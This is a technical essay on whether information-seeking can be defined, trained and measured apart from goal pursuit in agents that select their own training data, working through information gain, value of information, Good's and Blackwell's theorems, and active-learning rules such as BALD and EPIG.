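# Is information-seeking a separable capability in agents that select their own training data?

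## Agents that choose their own data, and five meanings of "separable"

Most machine-learning systems learn from data that people gathered in advance, but some choose part of their data themselves. A text classifier can request labels for the sentences it is least sure about, a game-playing program can try a move to see what follows, and a language model can write its own practice problems. These systems engage in *information-seeking*, which means choosing actions, questions or examples because of what they expect to learn from the outcomes. Most also engage in *goal pursuit*, which means choosing actions because of the task reward or outcome they expect. It is an open question whether engineers can define, train and measure information-seeking separately from goal pursuit, and whether data chosen by one learner will be useful to another.

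The answer matters to anyone who trains research agents, because a separable skill could have its own training signal and tests. It also bears on the dispute in AI safety over whether a system could run a research programme without goals of its own.

Developers already let language-model agents choose training data for other models. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent writes a small program that selects documents from a large pool. The system trains a small stand-in model on the selection, tests it, and returns the score to the agent, which then writes another program. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), GPT-5.4 trained other language models. Data-synthesis steps rose from 19 in the first two hours to 40 in the next two, and late in a run the agent studied the best model's remaining failures and added data aimed at them. In both systems a test score guides the choice of data, so watching them can't tell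 us whether the agent has learned something general about informative data or only what raises that score.

### The loop

The learner chooses some data, observes the outcome, updates itself, and chooses again in the light of the update.

In *active learning*, a form of supervised learning, the learner chooses which examples someone will label. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, simulated this with sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They hid the labels, then revealed those of a small random batch to begin training the model. The model scored each remaining sentence by how unsure it was of the label. They revealed the labels of the highest-scoring sentences, retrained the model, and repeated the process.

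In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. "The method finds its own data," as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, instead of being given a dataset. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) studies a simple case, agents that play Atari games. Each agent stores its most recent million moves and learns from batches drawn from that store. An agent that never steers left collects no data on steering left, so these agents occasionally take a random action. This is a crude form of *exploration*, which means acting to learn about an environment, possibly earning less immediate reward as a result.

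Self-play, as used here, splits the work between two roles. For example, a *proposer* writes a programming puzzle and a *solver* attempts it several times. A checker runs the answers, the solver trains on the results, and the proposer uses the success rate to adjust the difficulty of the next puzzle. Often one model fills both roles.

In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) sort systems by whether the model filters existing data, collects data by acting in an environment, or generates data from its own parameters. The film reviews, the Atari games and the puzzles roughly match these three groups. Even filtering alone can greatly reduce the amount of data a system has to process. Yang and colleagues cite Craw4LLM, a web crawler that scores links for their likely training value before visiting them. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal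 selection while crawling 21% of the pages.

The loop also has a weakness that training on a random sample does not. The learner's current predictions determine which examples it selects next, so if it makes confident but wrong predictions about some class of examples, it may never select them and the error may never be corrected.

### Weights and context

A language model keeps what it learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. When it answers a question, it also reads its *context*, the text currently in front of it, which may include pages that a search tool has just returned. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a searching model that chooses each action based on the question and the history so far, then answers based on the question and the full history. This process doesn't need to change the weights. If they stay fixed, clearing the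 context returns the model to its starting state. Web search is therefore information-seeking, but it is not by itself a way of choosing training data.

An agent that searches for information can also train on what it finds. Suppose a model's knowledge of the programming language Python stops at version 3.9. With search, it can fetch the notes on later versions every time someone asks. In *ALAS* (Atreja, 2025), an agent instead plans a syllabus, researches each topic on the web, and turns what it finds into question-and-answer pairs. The system then *fine-tunes* the model on the pairs (trains it further on a small, targeted set), tests it, trains it again on the questions it missed, and revises the syllabus. Afterwards the model can answer without looking anything up. Atreja reports that average accuracy on recent topics rose from 15% to 90%. That figure comes from a single-author preprint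 that used a language model as the grader and still has placeholders for some percentages, so it is better evidence that the method works than of how well it works.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning rewards the model according to how well it performs after training on that data, so it gets practice in choosing what to train on.

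The same loop arises when developers train a model on its own search records. Suppose an agent answers ten thousand questions using a search engine, and the developers keep the logs of queries, pages and answers. Both the content of the pages, as in Atreja's system, and the habit of searching can pass from those logs into the weights. Huang and colleagues describe Search-R1, which rewards a model for correct final answers and updates the whole policy (the rule by which it picks its next step) that produces both its reasoning and its queries. Either way, the queries the model chose earlier shape what it trains on later.

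As a middle case, some systems store what they find in an external memory that outlasts the conversation. MemRL, another system in Huang and colleagues' survey, leaves the language model's weights frozen and updates only its estimates of how useful each stored episode is.

### Entropy, and two kinds of uncertainty

To choose informative data, a learner needs some measure of what it does not know. The usual one is *entropy*. For an unknown with possible outcomes of probability p₁, p₂ and so on,

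H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, because most tosses come out as anyone would guess. Lowell and colleagues used this formula as one of their selection rules. A sentence that the model rates 50/50 between positive and negative goes to the annotator before a sentence that it rates 90/10.

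But high entropy does not always mean that there is something to learn. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. The forecast for the next toss of either coin is 50/50, so the entropy is 1 bit. One toss of the trick coin shows how every later toss will land, while even a thousand tosses of the fair coin don't help predict the next one.

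*Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, while *aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in outcomes that remains however much data the learner gathers. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data. A good information-seeker tries to reduce epistemic uncertainty. This is the idea behind *expected information gain*, the average drop in entropy about a stated unknown that an observation should bring.

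The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can shrink uncertainty that looked aleatoric. For the fair coin, that feature might be camera footage of the tosser's thumb. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is more critical of the distinction, arguing that researchers have attached several distinct formulas to each term and that two terms are too few for all the quantities they want to discuss. It also argues that how much uncertainty can be removed depends partly on the learner's policy for gathering data.

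### Five meanings of "separable"

Someone who calls information-seeking a separable capability could mean any of five things, and different evidence bears on each.

Information-seeking is *separable in definition* if it can be specified without naming a goal. The natural candidate is a rule such as "ask the question whose answer should reduce entropy most", which mentions beliefs and an unknown but no reward. A proof that one such rule ranks questions well for every goal would be strong evidence for separability. A demonstration that every such rule has a goal built into it would be evidence against, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* partly provides one. It starts with a decision and a loss function, which scores how bad each outcome is, and defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker still expects after taking the best available action. If the decision is to guess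 a number and the loss is squared error, this measure is the variance. If the decision is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, it is entropy. So people facing different decisions should not always use the same measure, and entropy is not neutral between those decisions. However, the goal built into entropy is only to forecast well, and it is debatable whether that should count as a goal.

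*Separable in planning* means that an agent can gather data before it knows its goal without needing many more steps. For example, a robot might map a warehouse overnight and learn in the morning which shelf it must reach. Its information-seeking is separable in this sense if the map works about as well for any shelf as a map made for that shelf, and didn't take much longer to make. The claim fails if preparing for every possible goal takes vastly more steps than preparing for the actual one.

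Information-seeking is *separable in training* if it improves under its own training signal, or in its own component, and the gain carries over to new tasks. Huang and colleagues describe a system, QREF, that comes close to the ideal test. Its developers trained only a query refiner, rewarded it for recovering more of the needed evidence, and left the reasoning agent unchanged. They report gains with several reasoning agents, though all of them used the same web-search setup. It would count against separability if the skill improved only when the whole system was trained on final answers, as in Search-R1, or if a separately trained searcher lost its advantage in unfamiliar settings. There is some sign of the second, since Huang and colleagues also cite work in which learned query strategies became less effective with a different search engine.

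Information-seeking is *separable in measurement* if we can grade it separately from how well the system uses what it finds. An agent may find the decisive document and misread it, or answer correctly from memory after a useless search. Final accuracy misjudges the search in both cases. Huang and colleagues propose a cleaner test, in which the examiner holds the task, the earlier steps and the remaining budget fixed, changes only the latest search result, and checks whether the agent's next action is a sensible response to it. If such scores stay the same when someone swaps the component that writes the answer, that is evidence for separability, but if they change with every swap, the test is measuring the whole system.

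Data is *portable across learners* if what one learner chose is equally useful to a different learner. The test is to train a second learner on the first one's selection, on its own selection, and on a random sample of the same size. If the second learner does as well with the first one's selection as with its own, that is evidence for portability. If it does worse than with the random sample, that is strong evidence against portability, because the first learner's choices harmed the second. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes Burr Settles's 2009 warning that a training set built through active learning is "inherently tied" to the model that built it. In an extreme case, Ostrovski and colleagues gave two Atari agents of identical design the same data in the same order, but let only one of them choose the moves. The passive agent generally failed to learn the game.

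Portability concerns which examples a learner picks. It is easily confused with whether one model can learn from another's answers. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a score on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell from 96.9% to 94.5% when the agent added solutions written by GPT-4.1 to the training data. The drop came from the borrowed solutions rather than the choice of problems.

A module can have some of these properties without the others. For example, developers could train a question-asking module separately from the classifier it is attached to, rewarding the module whenever the examples it picks raise the classifier's accuracy. That module is separable in training. Even if it also works on new subjects, it may be useless with a different classifier, because it has learned to find the gaps in the original one.

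Lowell and colleagues' results show how that could happen, although their selection rules were fixed rather than trained. In a task that involved telling subjective sentences from objective ones, an LSTM (a type of neural network) reached 87.6% accuracy when it trained on sentences it had chosen, and 86.7% when it trained on a random sample of the same size. Training on sentences chosen by two other kinds of model gave slightly lower accuracy than the random sample, at 86.3% and 85.8%. Across their text-classification experiments, a model's own choices beat random data in 60.9% of cases, while another model's choices did so in 37.5%. But when the task was to find the names of people and places in text, the benefit of selected data did carry over to other models.

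## Information gain and the value of information

Expected information gain is the natural candidate for a rule that defines information-seeking without specifying a goal. The main alternative is the *value of information*, which is how much an agent expects a particular decision to improve if it makes an observation first. The two measures often rank observations differently, and people disagree about whether information gain has a goal built in.

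### Three hidden bits

Suppose an agent is unsure about some unknown S and could run an experiment E. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, drew on Claude Shannon's information theory to score an experiment before anyone runs it:

EIG(E; S) = H(S) − Σₑ p(e) H(S | e)

H(S) is the entropy of the unknown under the agent's current beliefs. Each e is a possible result, p(e) is the probability the agent assigns to it, and H(S | e) is the entropy that would remain after seeing it. The sum averages over the results, so the formula gives the drop in entropy the agent should expect.

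Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) concerns what an observation is worth to someone with a decision to make. That quantity is

VOI(E) = Σₑ p(e) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) U(a, s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible value of the unknown, and U(a, s) is the payoff from taking action a when s is the truth. The agent's belief in s is p(s) now and p(s | e) after seeing result e. The first half of the formula is the expected payoff if the agent sees the result before choosing the best action. The second half is the expected payoff of the best action if it acts immediately.

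Suppose that someone flips three fair coins out of the agent's sight to set three bits, A, B and C. The agent earns 1 if it guesses A correctly and nothing otherwise. The eight possible states are equally likely, so the entropy of the whole state is 3 bits.

Experiment X reveals B and C. This leaves two possible states, or 1 bit of entropy, so the information gain is 2 bits. But the agent still has a 50% chance of guessing A correctly, so the value of X is 0. Experiment Y reveals A. This leaves four possible states, so the gain is only 1 bit, but the expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 1, so the value of Y is 0.5. An agent that maximises its information about the whole state and has time for only one experiment will run X and still have to guess A at random.

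The agent could also watch someone flip an unrelated coin. The outcome has 1 bit of entropy because the agent can't predict it, but seeing it teaches the agent nothing about A, B or C, so both the gain and the value are 0. An agent that mistakes unpredictable outcomes for informative ones can watch such a coin forever. Exploration researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

| Observation | Entropy of the result | Gain about the whole state | Gain about A | Value if the agent must guess A | Value if it must guess all three bits |
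|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (reveals B and C) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Y (reveals A) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Unrelated coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X is useless for guessing A because it is unrelated to A, but relevant information can also have no value. Suppose that A is 1 with probability 0.9, and that the agent can read a sensor that reports A correctly 75% of the time. A reading of 1 raises the probability to about 0.96, and a reading of 0 lowers it to 0.75. The expected information gain about A is about 0.07 bits. But the agent would guess 1 without the sensor and still guesses 1 after either reading, so the value is 0. The sensor would have to be more than 90% accurate before a single reading could change the guess.

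A reading of 0 also leaves the agent less certain, raising the entropy of A from 0.47 bits to 0.81. Entropy has to fall only on average over the possible readings. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argues that nobody should regret or discard such an observation, because it is a sign that the earlier confidence was misplaced.

Three independent readings from the same sensor do have some value. If all three are 0, which happens about 5.6% of the time, the probability that A is 1 falls to 0.25 and the agent switches its guess. The three readings together are therefore worth about 0.03, although one or two alone are worth nothing. An agent that considers only the value of the next reading would never take the first one, but an agent that chooses readings by their information gain about A would. So information gain may be a useful guide even for someone who cares only about the payoff,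 provided that the gain is about the unknown the payoff depends on.

### The argument that information gain needs no goal

Lindley applied his measure to problems where the object of experimenting is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". We can turn that remark into an argument:

1. The formula for information gain has two inputs: the agent's beliefs about the unknown, and the probability of each result under each possibility. Neither is a preference.
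2. An agent can have both before anyone gives it a task.
3. So two agents with the same beliefs will give every experiment the same score, even if they want opposite things. Someone who wins by guessing A correctly and someone who wins by guessing it wrongly both score X at 2 bits and Y at 1 bit.
4. "Run the experiment with the highest score" is a complete instruction, because it settles what the agent does next.
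5. Therefore someone can specify information-seeking in full without naming a goal.

The third step is sound as long as both agents are asking about the same unknown. The fourth is much weaker, because an agent can't follow the instruction until someone specifies what the information should be about and what resources the agent may use to get it. Entropy is also probably less free of preferences than the first step suggests.

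### Choosing the unknown

If the unknown is the whole state, X yields 2 bits and Y yields 1. If the unknown is A, Y yields 1 bit and X yields none, and if it is B, X yields more by the same margin. The agent's beliefs are identical in all three cases, so whoever chooses the unknown also determines which experiment the agent will run, and would usually base that choice on the agent's purpose.

An agent with no goal can take everything as its unknown in the example, because the example contains only three bits. In a warehouse, "everything" would include the position of every speck of dust, and a robot that counted all bits equally would have reason to spend its time locating dust. Whoever builds the robot's model leaves the dust out because it doesn't matter to anything the robot will have to do.

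Statisticians studying the same model may want to learn its parameters or to predict its next observation. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) treats information about each as a separate measure of a sample's value. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, with both rates equally likely. Finding out which rate is correct gives 1 bit of information about the parameter, but only about 0.03 bits about the next toss. In machine learning, the selection rule BALD targets information about a model's parameters, while EPIG targets information about its predictions.

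If an experiment has zero gain about the whole state, its result is independent of the state, so it can't help any agent whose payoff depends only on the state and the agent's own action. The unrelated coin is an example. A small gain also limits an experiment's value. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the value can't exceed √(0.35 × gain), with the gain measured in bits. The limit is 0.59 for a gain of 1 bit, not far above the 0.5 that Y achieves, and about 0.16 for the 0.07-bit sensor. An agent without a goal can therefore safely discard observations that carry almost no information, but it can't use gain to rank the rest, because a large gain doesn't guarantee any value for a particular goal.

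### Pricing the observation

Observations take time, money or computing power, and Lindley's formula has no term for any of them. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that, costs aside, choosing an experiment usually means maximising some measure of information, and that there is no universal agreement on which measures qualify.

An obvious fix is to divide the gain by the resources used. If X takes three minutes and Y takes one, X yields 0.67 bits per minute about the whole state and Y yields 1, so Y now ranks above X. This works if only one kind of resource is involved. If X uses money and Y wears out a sensor, someone has to decide how much money a sensor is worth. The ratio also doesn't determine when the agent should stop, because 0.01 bits per minute may or may not be worth the time. Stopping is simple for the agent that earns 1 by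 guessing A. It should give up as much as 0.5 for Y and nothing for X, because the value of the information and what the agent gives up are in the same units.

*The Agent Capability Problem* (Lutati, 2025), a single-author preprint, proposes that AI agents choose the action with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost, where the information is about whether a candidate solution meets the goal. This is information search, as Lutati says, but the goal enters the rule twice, because applying it requires first specifying what counts as a solution and what each action costs.

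A defender of separability can accept all this and still make a more modest claim: the method can be independent of any particular goal, although an agent can't act on it until someone specifies the unknown and the price. An engineer could write and test a procedure for estimating information gain and leave both for the user to fill in, just as programmers can write route-planning software without knowing the destination. I think this is the right way to read the definition of expected information gain, which has always referred to a *stated* unknown.

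### Information gain as a payoff

As the previous section mentioned, entropy is the right measure of uncertainty for someone whose decision is to state probabilities. A short derivation of this result shows that information gain is a special case of the value of information.

Suppose that the agent's task is to announce a probability r(s) for each possible value s of the unknown. When the truth comes out, it receives the logarithm, log₂ r(s), of the probability it gave to the true value. This is the *logarithmic score*. It is 0 for an agent that was certain and right, and becomes more negative the less probability the agent gave to the truth. If the agent's real beliefs are p(s), it expects to receive

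Σₛ p(s) log₂ r(s)

and this is highest when r equals p, so the agent does best by reporting what it believes. Its expected payoff is then Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s), which is −H(S). If it runs the experiment first, it expects −Σₑ p(e) H(S | e). The value of the experiment is the second figure minus the first, or H(S) − Σₑ p(e) H(S | e). That is exactly the expected information gain.

Changing the payoff changes the value of a reading from the 75%-accurate sensor, even though the agent's beliefs and the sensor stay the same. An agent that must guess A gains nothing from a reading. An agent that must forecast A under the logarithmic score expects −0.47 without the reading and −0.40 with it, so the reading is worth 0.07 to that agent.

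Other tasks give other measures. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, replaced entropy with a general *uncertainty function*, which can be any suitable rule that assigns a non-negative amount of uncertainty to a set of beliefs. He defined the information in an experiment as the expected drop in uncertainty, and remarked that experimenters would typically choose the function according to how they planned to use the knowledge. In the later paper, he covered the payoffs behind variance and entropy, and also the three-bit agent's situation, in which a prize for naming the exact value makes the probability of the most likely value the measure. He concluded that choosing a measure amounts to choosing a payoff in some decision, so measures that depend on a utility are not clearly separate from measures that depend only on beliefs.

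Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, set three requirements for a measure of the information in a piece of news. News can't contain a negative amount of information, news that leaves beliefs unchanged contains none, and the order in which someone reads several items makes no difference, on average, to the total. They proved that a measure meets all three if and only if it is the value of news in some decision problem. The plain distance between the old beliefs and the new ones is not the value of news in any decision problem, even though it looks like the most neutral measure.

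Any well-behaved measure of information is therefore one that some goal-directed agent would use. On this view, seeking information is one goal among many and competes with the others in the ordinary way. For example, an agent with the logarithmic score on the whole state may prefer experiment X, while an agent with a prize for A prefers experiment Y. If there is time for only one experiment, one of the agents will not get the experiment it prefers.

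I don't think this entirely defeats the argument for a goal-free definition. A system can follow a rule that matches some payoff without having been built to earn that payoff. This payoff is also odd, because it depends on how well the agent's forecasts match the world and not on what the world is like. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, separates the pragmatic value of evidence, which comes from better decisions, from its epistemic value, which comes from more accurate beliefs. One can still say that information gain doesn't specify a goal if "goal" means only outcomes in the world, but not if accurate beliefs count as a goal.

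### Good's theorem on free information

An agent with any ordinary goal should take an observation if it is free. I. J. Good published a three-page proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had made a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved a version in a note he never published.

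The idea is that an agent that looks first can still do whatever it would have done without looking. To make that precise, let f(a, e) be the part of action a's expected payoff that comes from the cases where the result is e:

f(a, e) = Σₛ p(s) p(e | s) U(a, s)

where p(e | s) is the probability of result e if s is the truth. An agent that acts at once must choose one action for all the results together, so its best expected payoff is maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e). An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each result, and expects Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e). The best sum can't exceed the sum of the bests, so

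Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e)

For experiment Y, f is 0.5 when the guess matches the revealed bit and 0 when it doesn't. Looking first gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and guessing without looking gives 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the result, as with X and with the 75%-accurate sensor. Otherwise looking first is strictly better.

The proof depends on conditions that can fail. The agent must maximise expected payoff, update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and get the observation at negligible cost, and looking must not change the payoffs. If the organisers of the guessing game disqualify anyone who peeks at A, peeking leaves the agent worse off. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler describes the standard reply, that apparent exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning.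 That reply works for the peeking case but is less convincing for agents that follow a different theory of choice. Pettigrew discusses how the result differs for agents that give extra weight to risk, or that have ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones.

The theorem supports separability less than it seems to. An agent with no idea of its goal can rely on it to accept X, Y and even the unrelated coin if all three take no time or other resources, but can't use it to choose between them. An agent that selects its own training data nearly always has to choose, because time spent on one label, experiment or practice problem can't be spent on another.

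### When one experiment is better for every goal

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision. In the three-bit example, an experiment that reveals both A and B is at least as good as Y for every goal, because the agent can ignore B. Under Blackwell's general condition, one experiment is at least as good as another for every goal if someone who has its result could reproduce the other experiment by adding noise to that result, without knowing the truth. Y meets this condition relative to the 75%-accurate sensor, because anyone who knows A can reproduce the sensor by misreporting A a quarter of the time.

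This is sufficient because an agent with the better result could add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with the noisier one. It is harder to prove the converse, that an experiment which is better for every goal must be able to reproduce the other in this way. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for unknowns with two possible values. Sherman and Stein proved the equivalence for all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that removed that restriction.

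Blackwell's 1951 paper also gives a practical example, in which 2% of a population carry a gene variant and 30% have a disease. A researcher has to decide whether the two are independent or occur together at one other specified rate. She can sample carriers and check them for the disease, sample people with the disease and check them for the variant, or sample from either of the groups without the trait. Blackwell proved that she should always sample from the rarest group, here the carriers. This holds however serious each kind of error would be, so the best sampling method doesn't depend on what she will use the answer for. No mixture of the four methods does better with the same number of people.

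QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a third condition, credited to DeGroot, that is equivalent to one experiment being better than another for every goal. The better experiment must lower expected uncertainty at least as much as the other under every concave uncertainty function. A function is concave if mixing two sets of beliefs never gives less uncertainty than the average of the two. Entropy is concave, so the better experiment's expected information gain is at least as large.

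But most pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way. X and Y can't, because adding noise to B and C can't produce A, and adding noise to A can't produce B and C. Even in the gene example, two of the four sampling methods, sampling people with the disease and sampling people without it, are incomparable. Blackwell's condition is demanding because the noise has to reproduce the weaker experiment exactly under every possible state.

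Another of Blackwell's examples, adapted here to soil probes, shows how demanding this condition is. The first probe never beeps in dry soil, beeps half the time in moist soil, and always beeps in soaked soil. The second is almost pure noise, with beep rates of 49%, 50% and 52%, yet it is more useful for some decisions. Suppose that a gardener thinks the soil is moist with probability one half, and dry or soaked with probability one quarter each, and wins 1 for saying correctly whether it is moist. The first probe beeps half the time whether or not the soil is moist, so it has no value to her. The second beeps 50% of the time in moist soil and 50.5% otherwise, which gives it a value of 0.0025. But the expected information gain about the three soil states is 0.5 bits for the first probe and about 0.0003 bits for the second. For the first probe to be at least as useful under every payoff, the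 second probe's middle rate would have to lie exactly halfway between its other two.

One noisy channel can carry at least as many bits of information about its input as another, whatever the agent's starting beliefs, and still be less useful for some decision. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) discuss such pairs in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* and show that this can happen even when the channel that carries less information was made from the other by merging some of the inputs.

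We can rank more pairs of experiments when we specify the goals more fully. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) considers only decisions between two actions and problems that add up the payoffs from several such decisions. Under this restriction, it can rank pairs that Blackwell's condition leaves unranked. If we fully specify a single goal, we can rank every pair, because each experiment then has one value.

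An agent that doesn't yet know its goal can weight each possible goal by its probability. Suppose that it must choose between X and Y now, and will learn afterwards which of the three bits it has to guess. If each bit is equally likely, X is worth 0.33 on average and Y is worth 0.17, the same two-to-one ratio as their information gains about the whole state. But if there is an 80% chance that the prize will be for guessing A and a 10% chance for each of the others, X is worth 0.1 and Y is worth 0.4. In this example, counting bits about the whole state ranks the experiments as if the agent were equally likely to have to guess each bit.

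## Active learning, and whether chosen data helps another learner

Active learning applies the measures from the previous section in practice. Each unlabelled example is a possible experiment, its label is the result, and the learner can obtain only some of the labels. Researchers in this field have also tested portability directly, by training one model on examples that a different model selected.

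### The procedure

The film-review experiment in the first section used *pool-based* active learning, in which the learner chooses from a fixed pool of unlabelled examples. Lowell and colleagues set aside 20% of their 10,662 sentences for testing, which left a pool of about 8,500. They labelled a random 2.5% of the pool, about 210 sentences, before the model began choosing, because an untrained model can't produce useful scores. When the training set reached 10% and then 20% of the pool, they compared the model's accuracy with that of a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

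### The best case, and why it is rare

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 water samples arranged from least to most salty. An alga grows in every sample up to some unknown salinity and in none above it. Labelling a sample means testing whether the alga grows in it.

The switch from growth to no growth can fall in 1,001 places. If the laboratory tests the middle sample and the alga grows, the switch must be higher up, which rules out about half of those places. Testing the middle of what remains halves them again. Ten tests are always enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is more than 1,001. Ten tests of random samples would leave about 170 samples undecided on average. Testing in random order would take about 667 tests, on average, to cover the two samples on either side of the switch.

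Halving works well because each test has an expected information gain of about 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no result can provide, and the laboratory starts with just under 10 bits of uncertainty. Small changes to the problem remove most of the saving.

Suppose instead that the alga can grow in at most one sample, and nothing indicates which. There are still 1,001 possibilities and 10 bits of uncertainty. But the first test will almost certainly show no growth, which rules out only one possibility, so its expected gain is about 0.01 bits. The laboratory will need about 500 tests on average, and no selection rule can do better than random order.

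A single wrong test result also makes the halving procedure fail, because it continues in the wrong half and never returns to the correct one. If 10% of tests give the wrong result, all ten results will be right only 35% of the time. A different procedure can allow for errors, but each test now provides at most 0.53 bits, so even an ideal procedure needs about 19 tests.

Finally, the assumption of a single switch may be wrong. If the alga also grows in a band of very salty samples, halving will find one upper limit of growth but won't reveal that there is another.

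Text classification involves all three difficulties, and the savings there are much less dependable. At least one selection rule beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training size that Lowell and colleagues report. But someone starting a real project has to pick one rule in advance, so the 60.9% given earlier for individual rules is more relevant. Checking which rule works would require the large random sample of labels that active learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Minor design decisions also mattered. Lowell and colleagues at first got results very different from those of an earlier study with a similar set-up, and traced much of the difference to the two studies' use of different ready-made word representations.

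### Three ways to score an example

The simplest rule is *uncertainty sampling*, the entropy rule from the film-review experiment. It scores an example x by H(y | x), the entropy of the model's prediction for its label y. This rule can't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so it gives the same score to a fair coin and to a trick coin with two identical faces when the model doesn't know which face the trick coin has.

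Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a rule that does distinguish them, known as BALD. It requires a model that keeps many possible settings θ of its parameters, each weighted by how probable it is given the labels so far:

BALD(x) = H(y | x) − E_θ[H(y | x, θ)]

The first term is the entropy of the weighted average prediction. The second is the average entropy of the individual settings' predictions. The score is high when the settings make confident predictions that disagree. For the fair coin, every setting predicts 50/50, so the score is 0. For the trick coin, half of the settings predict heads with certainty and half predict tails, so the score is 1 bit.

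BALD equals the expected information gain about the model's parameters. Computing that gain directly would mean measuring entropy over all the parameters at once, and updating the model for every candidate and every label it might receive. Because information is symmetric, Houlsby and colleagues could instead compute how much knowing the parameters would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the label. This gives the same value and requires only the entropy of a label.

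Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, argued that the parameters are usually the wrong unknown, because people who train a classifier mostly care about its predictions. Their rule, EPIG, is

EPIG(x) = E_x\*[H(y\* | x\*) − E_y[H(y\* | x\*, x, y)]]

Here x\* is a random example of the kind the model will have to handle, and y\* is its label. The score is how much learning the label of x should reduce uncertainty about y\*, averaged over the possible labels of x and many draws of x\*.

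The three rules can pick three different examples from the same pool. Suppose that a British company is training a model to mark customer messages as urgent or not urgent, and can afford one more label. There are three candidates:

- An ambiguous message, which annotators would call urgent half the time however much the model learned.
- A message in Portuguese. The model puts the chance that it is urgent at 60%, and one label would settle how to treat all such messages, but none of the company's customers write in Portuguese.
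- A message about a refund. The model puts the chance at 80%, and one label would settle how to treat all refund messages, which make up half of the messages the company will receive.

| Message | Uncertainty sampling | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | **1.00** | 0 | 0 |
| Portuguese | 0.97 | **0.97** | 0 |
| Refund | 0.72 | 0.72 | **0.36** |

Uncertainty sampling picks a message that can't teach the model anything, and BALD picks one that would teach it something it will never use. EPIG picks the refund message. If the company moves its business to Lisbon, so that 60% of its messages are in Portuguese and 20% are about refunds, the EPIG scores become 0.58 for the Portuguese message and 0.14 for the refund message. The BALD scores don't change, because the model's beliefs are the same.

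This is a practical case of the choice of unknown discussed in the previous section. Houlsby and colleagues consider it an advantage that information-based selection is "agnostic to the decision task at hand", since the person collecting the data may not know the eventual task, or may want the model to do well on several. Bickford Smith and colleagues reply that a selection rule that doesn't account for how people will use the model can't ensure that the data is relevant.

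They also prove that the mismatch can be unlimited. In their example, a model learns a curve from noisy readings, but the user needs the curve's height only between 0 and 1. The readings are at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². When M is large, the readings are so far apart that each one covers a new stretch of the curve and provides half a bit of information. A thousand readings therefore provide roughly 500 bits about the whole curve. But as M grows, the information the readings provide about the stretch between 0 and 1 approaches zero.

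BALD can go wrong this way in practice. In 100 runs of a simulated task with 100,000 unlabelled points and 50 labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did far worse than random selection because it tended to choose points at the far edges of the data. It did worse as the pool grew, since a larger pool contains more unusual points. They then trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using a pool that contained all ten digits. EPIG beat both BALD and random selection, and its lead over BALD was larger than in a version of the task where every digit mattered.

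One result is more encouraging for a goal-free definition. EPIG still performed strongly when it drew its target examples from the mixed pool, with no specification that only 1s and 7s mattered. The labels partly revealed this, because the annotator marked every other digit "neither". Still, the result suggests that "reduce uncertainty about typical predictions" can be a workable default when the model's exact use is unknown, although what counts as typical then depends on whoever assembled the pool.

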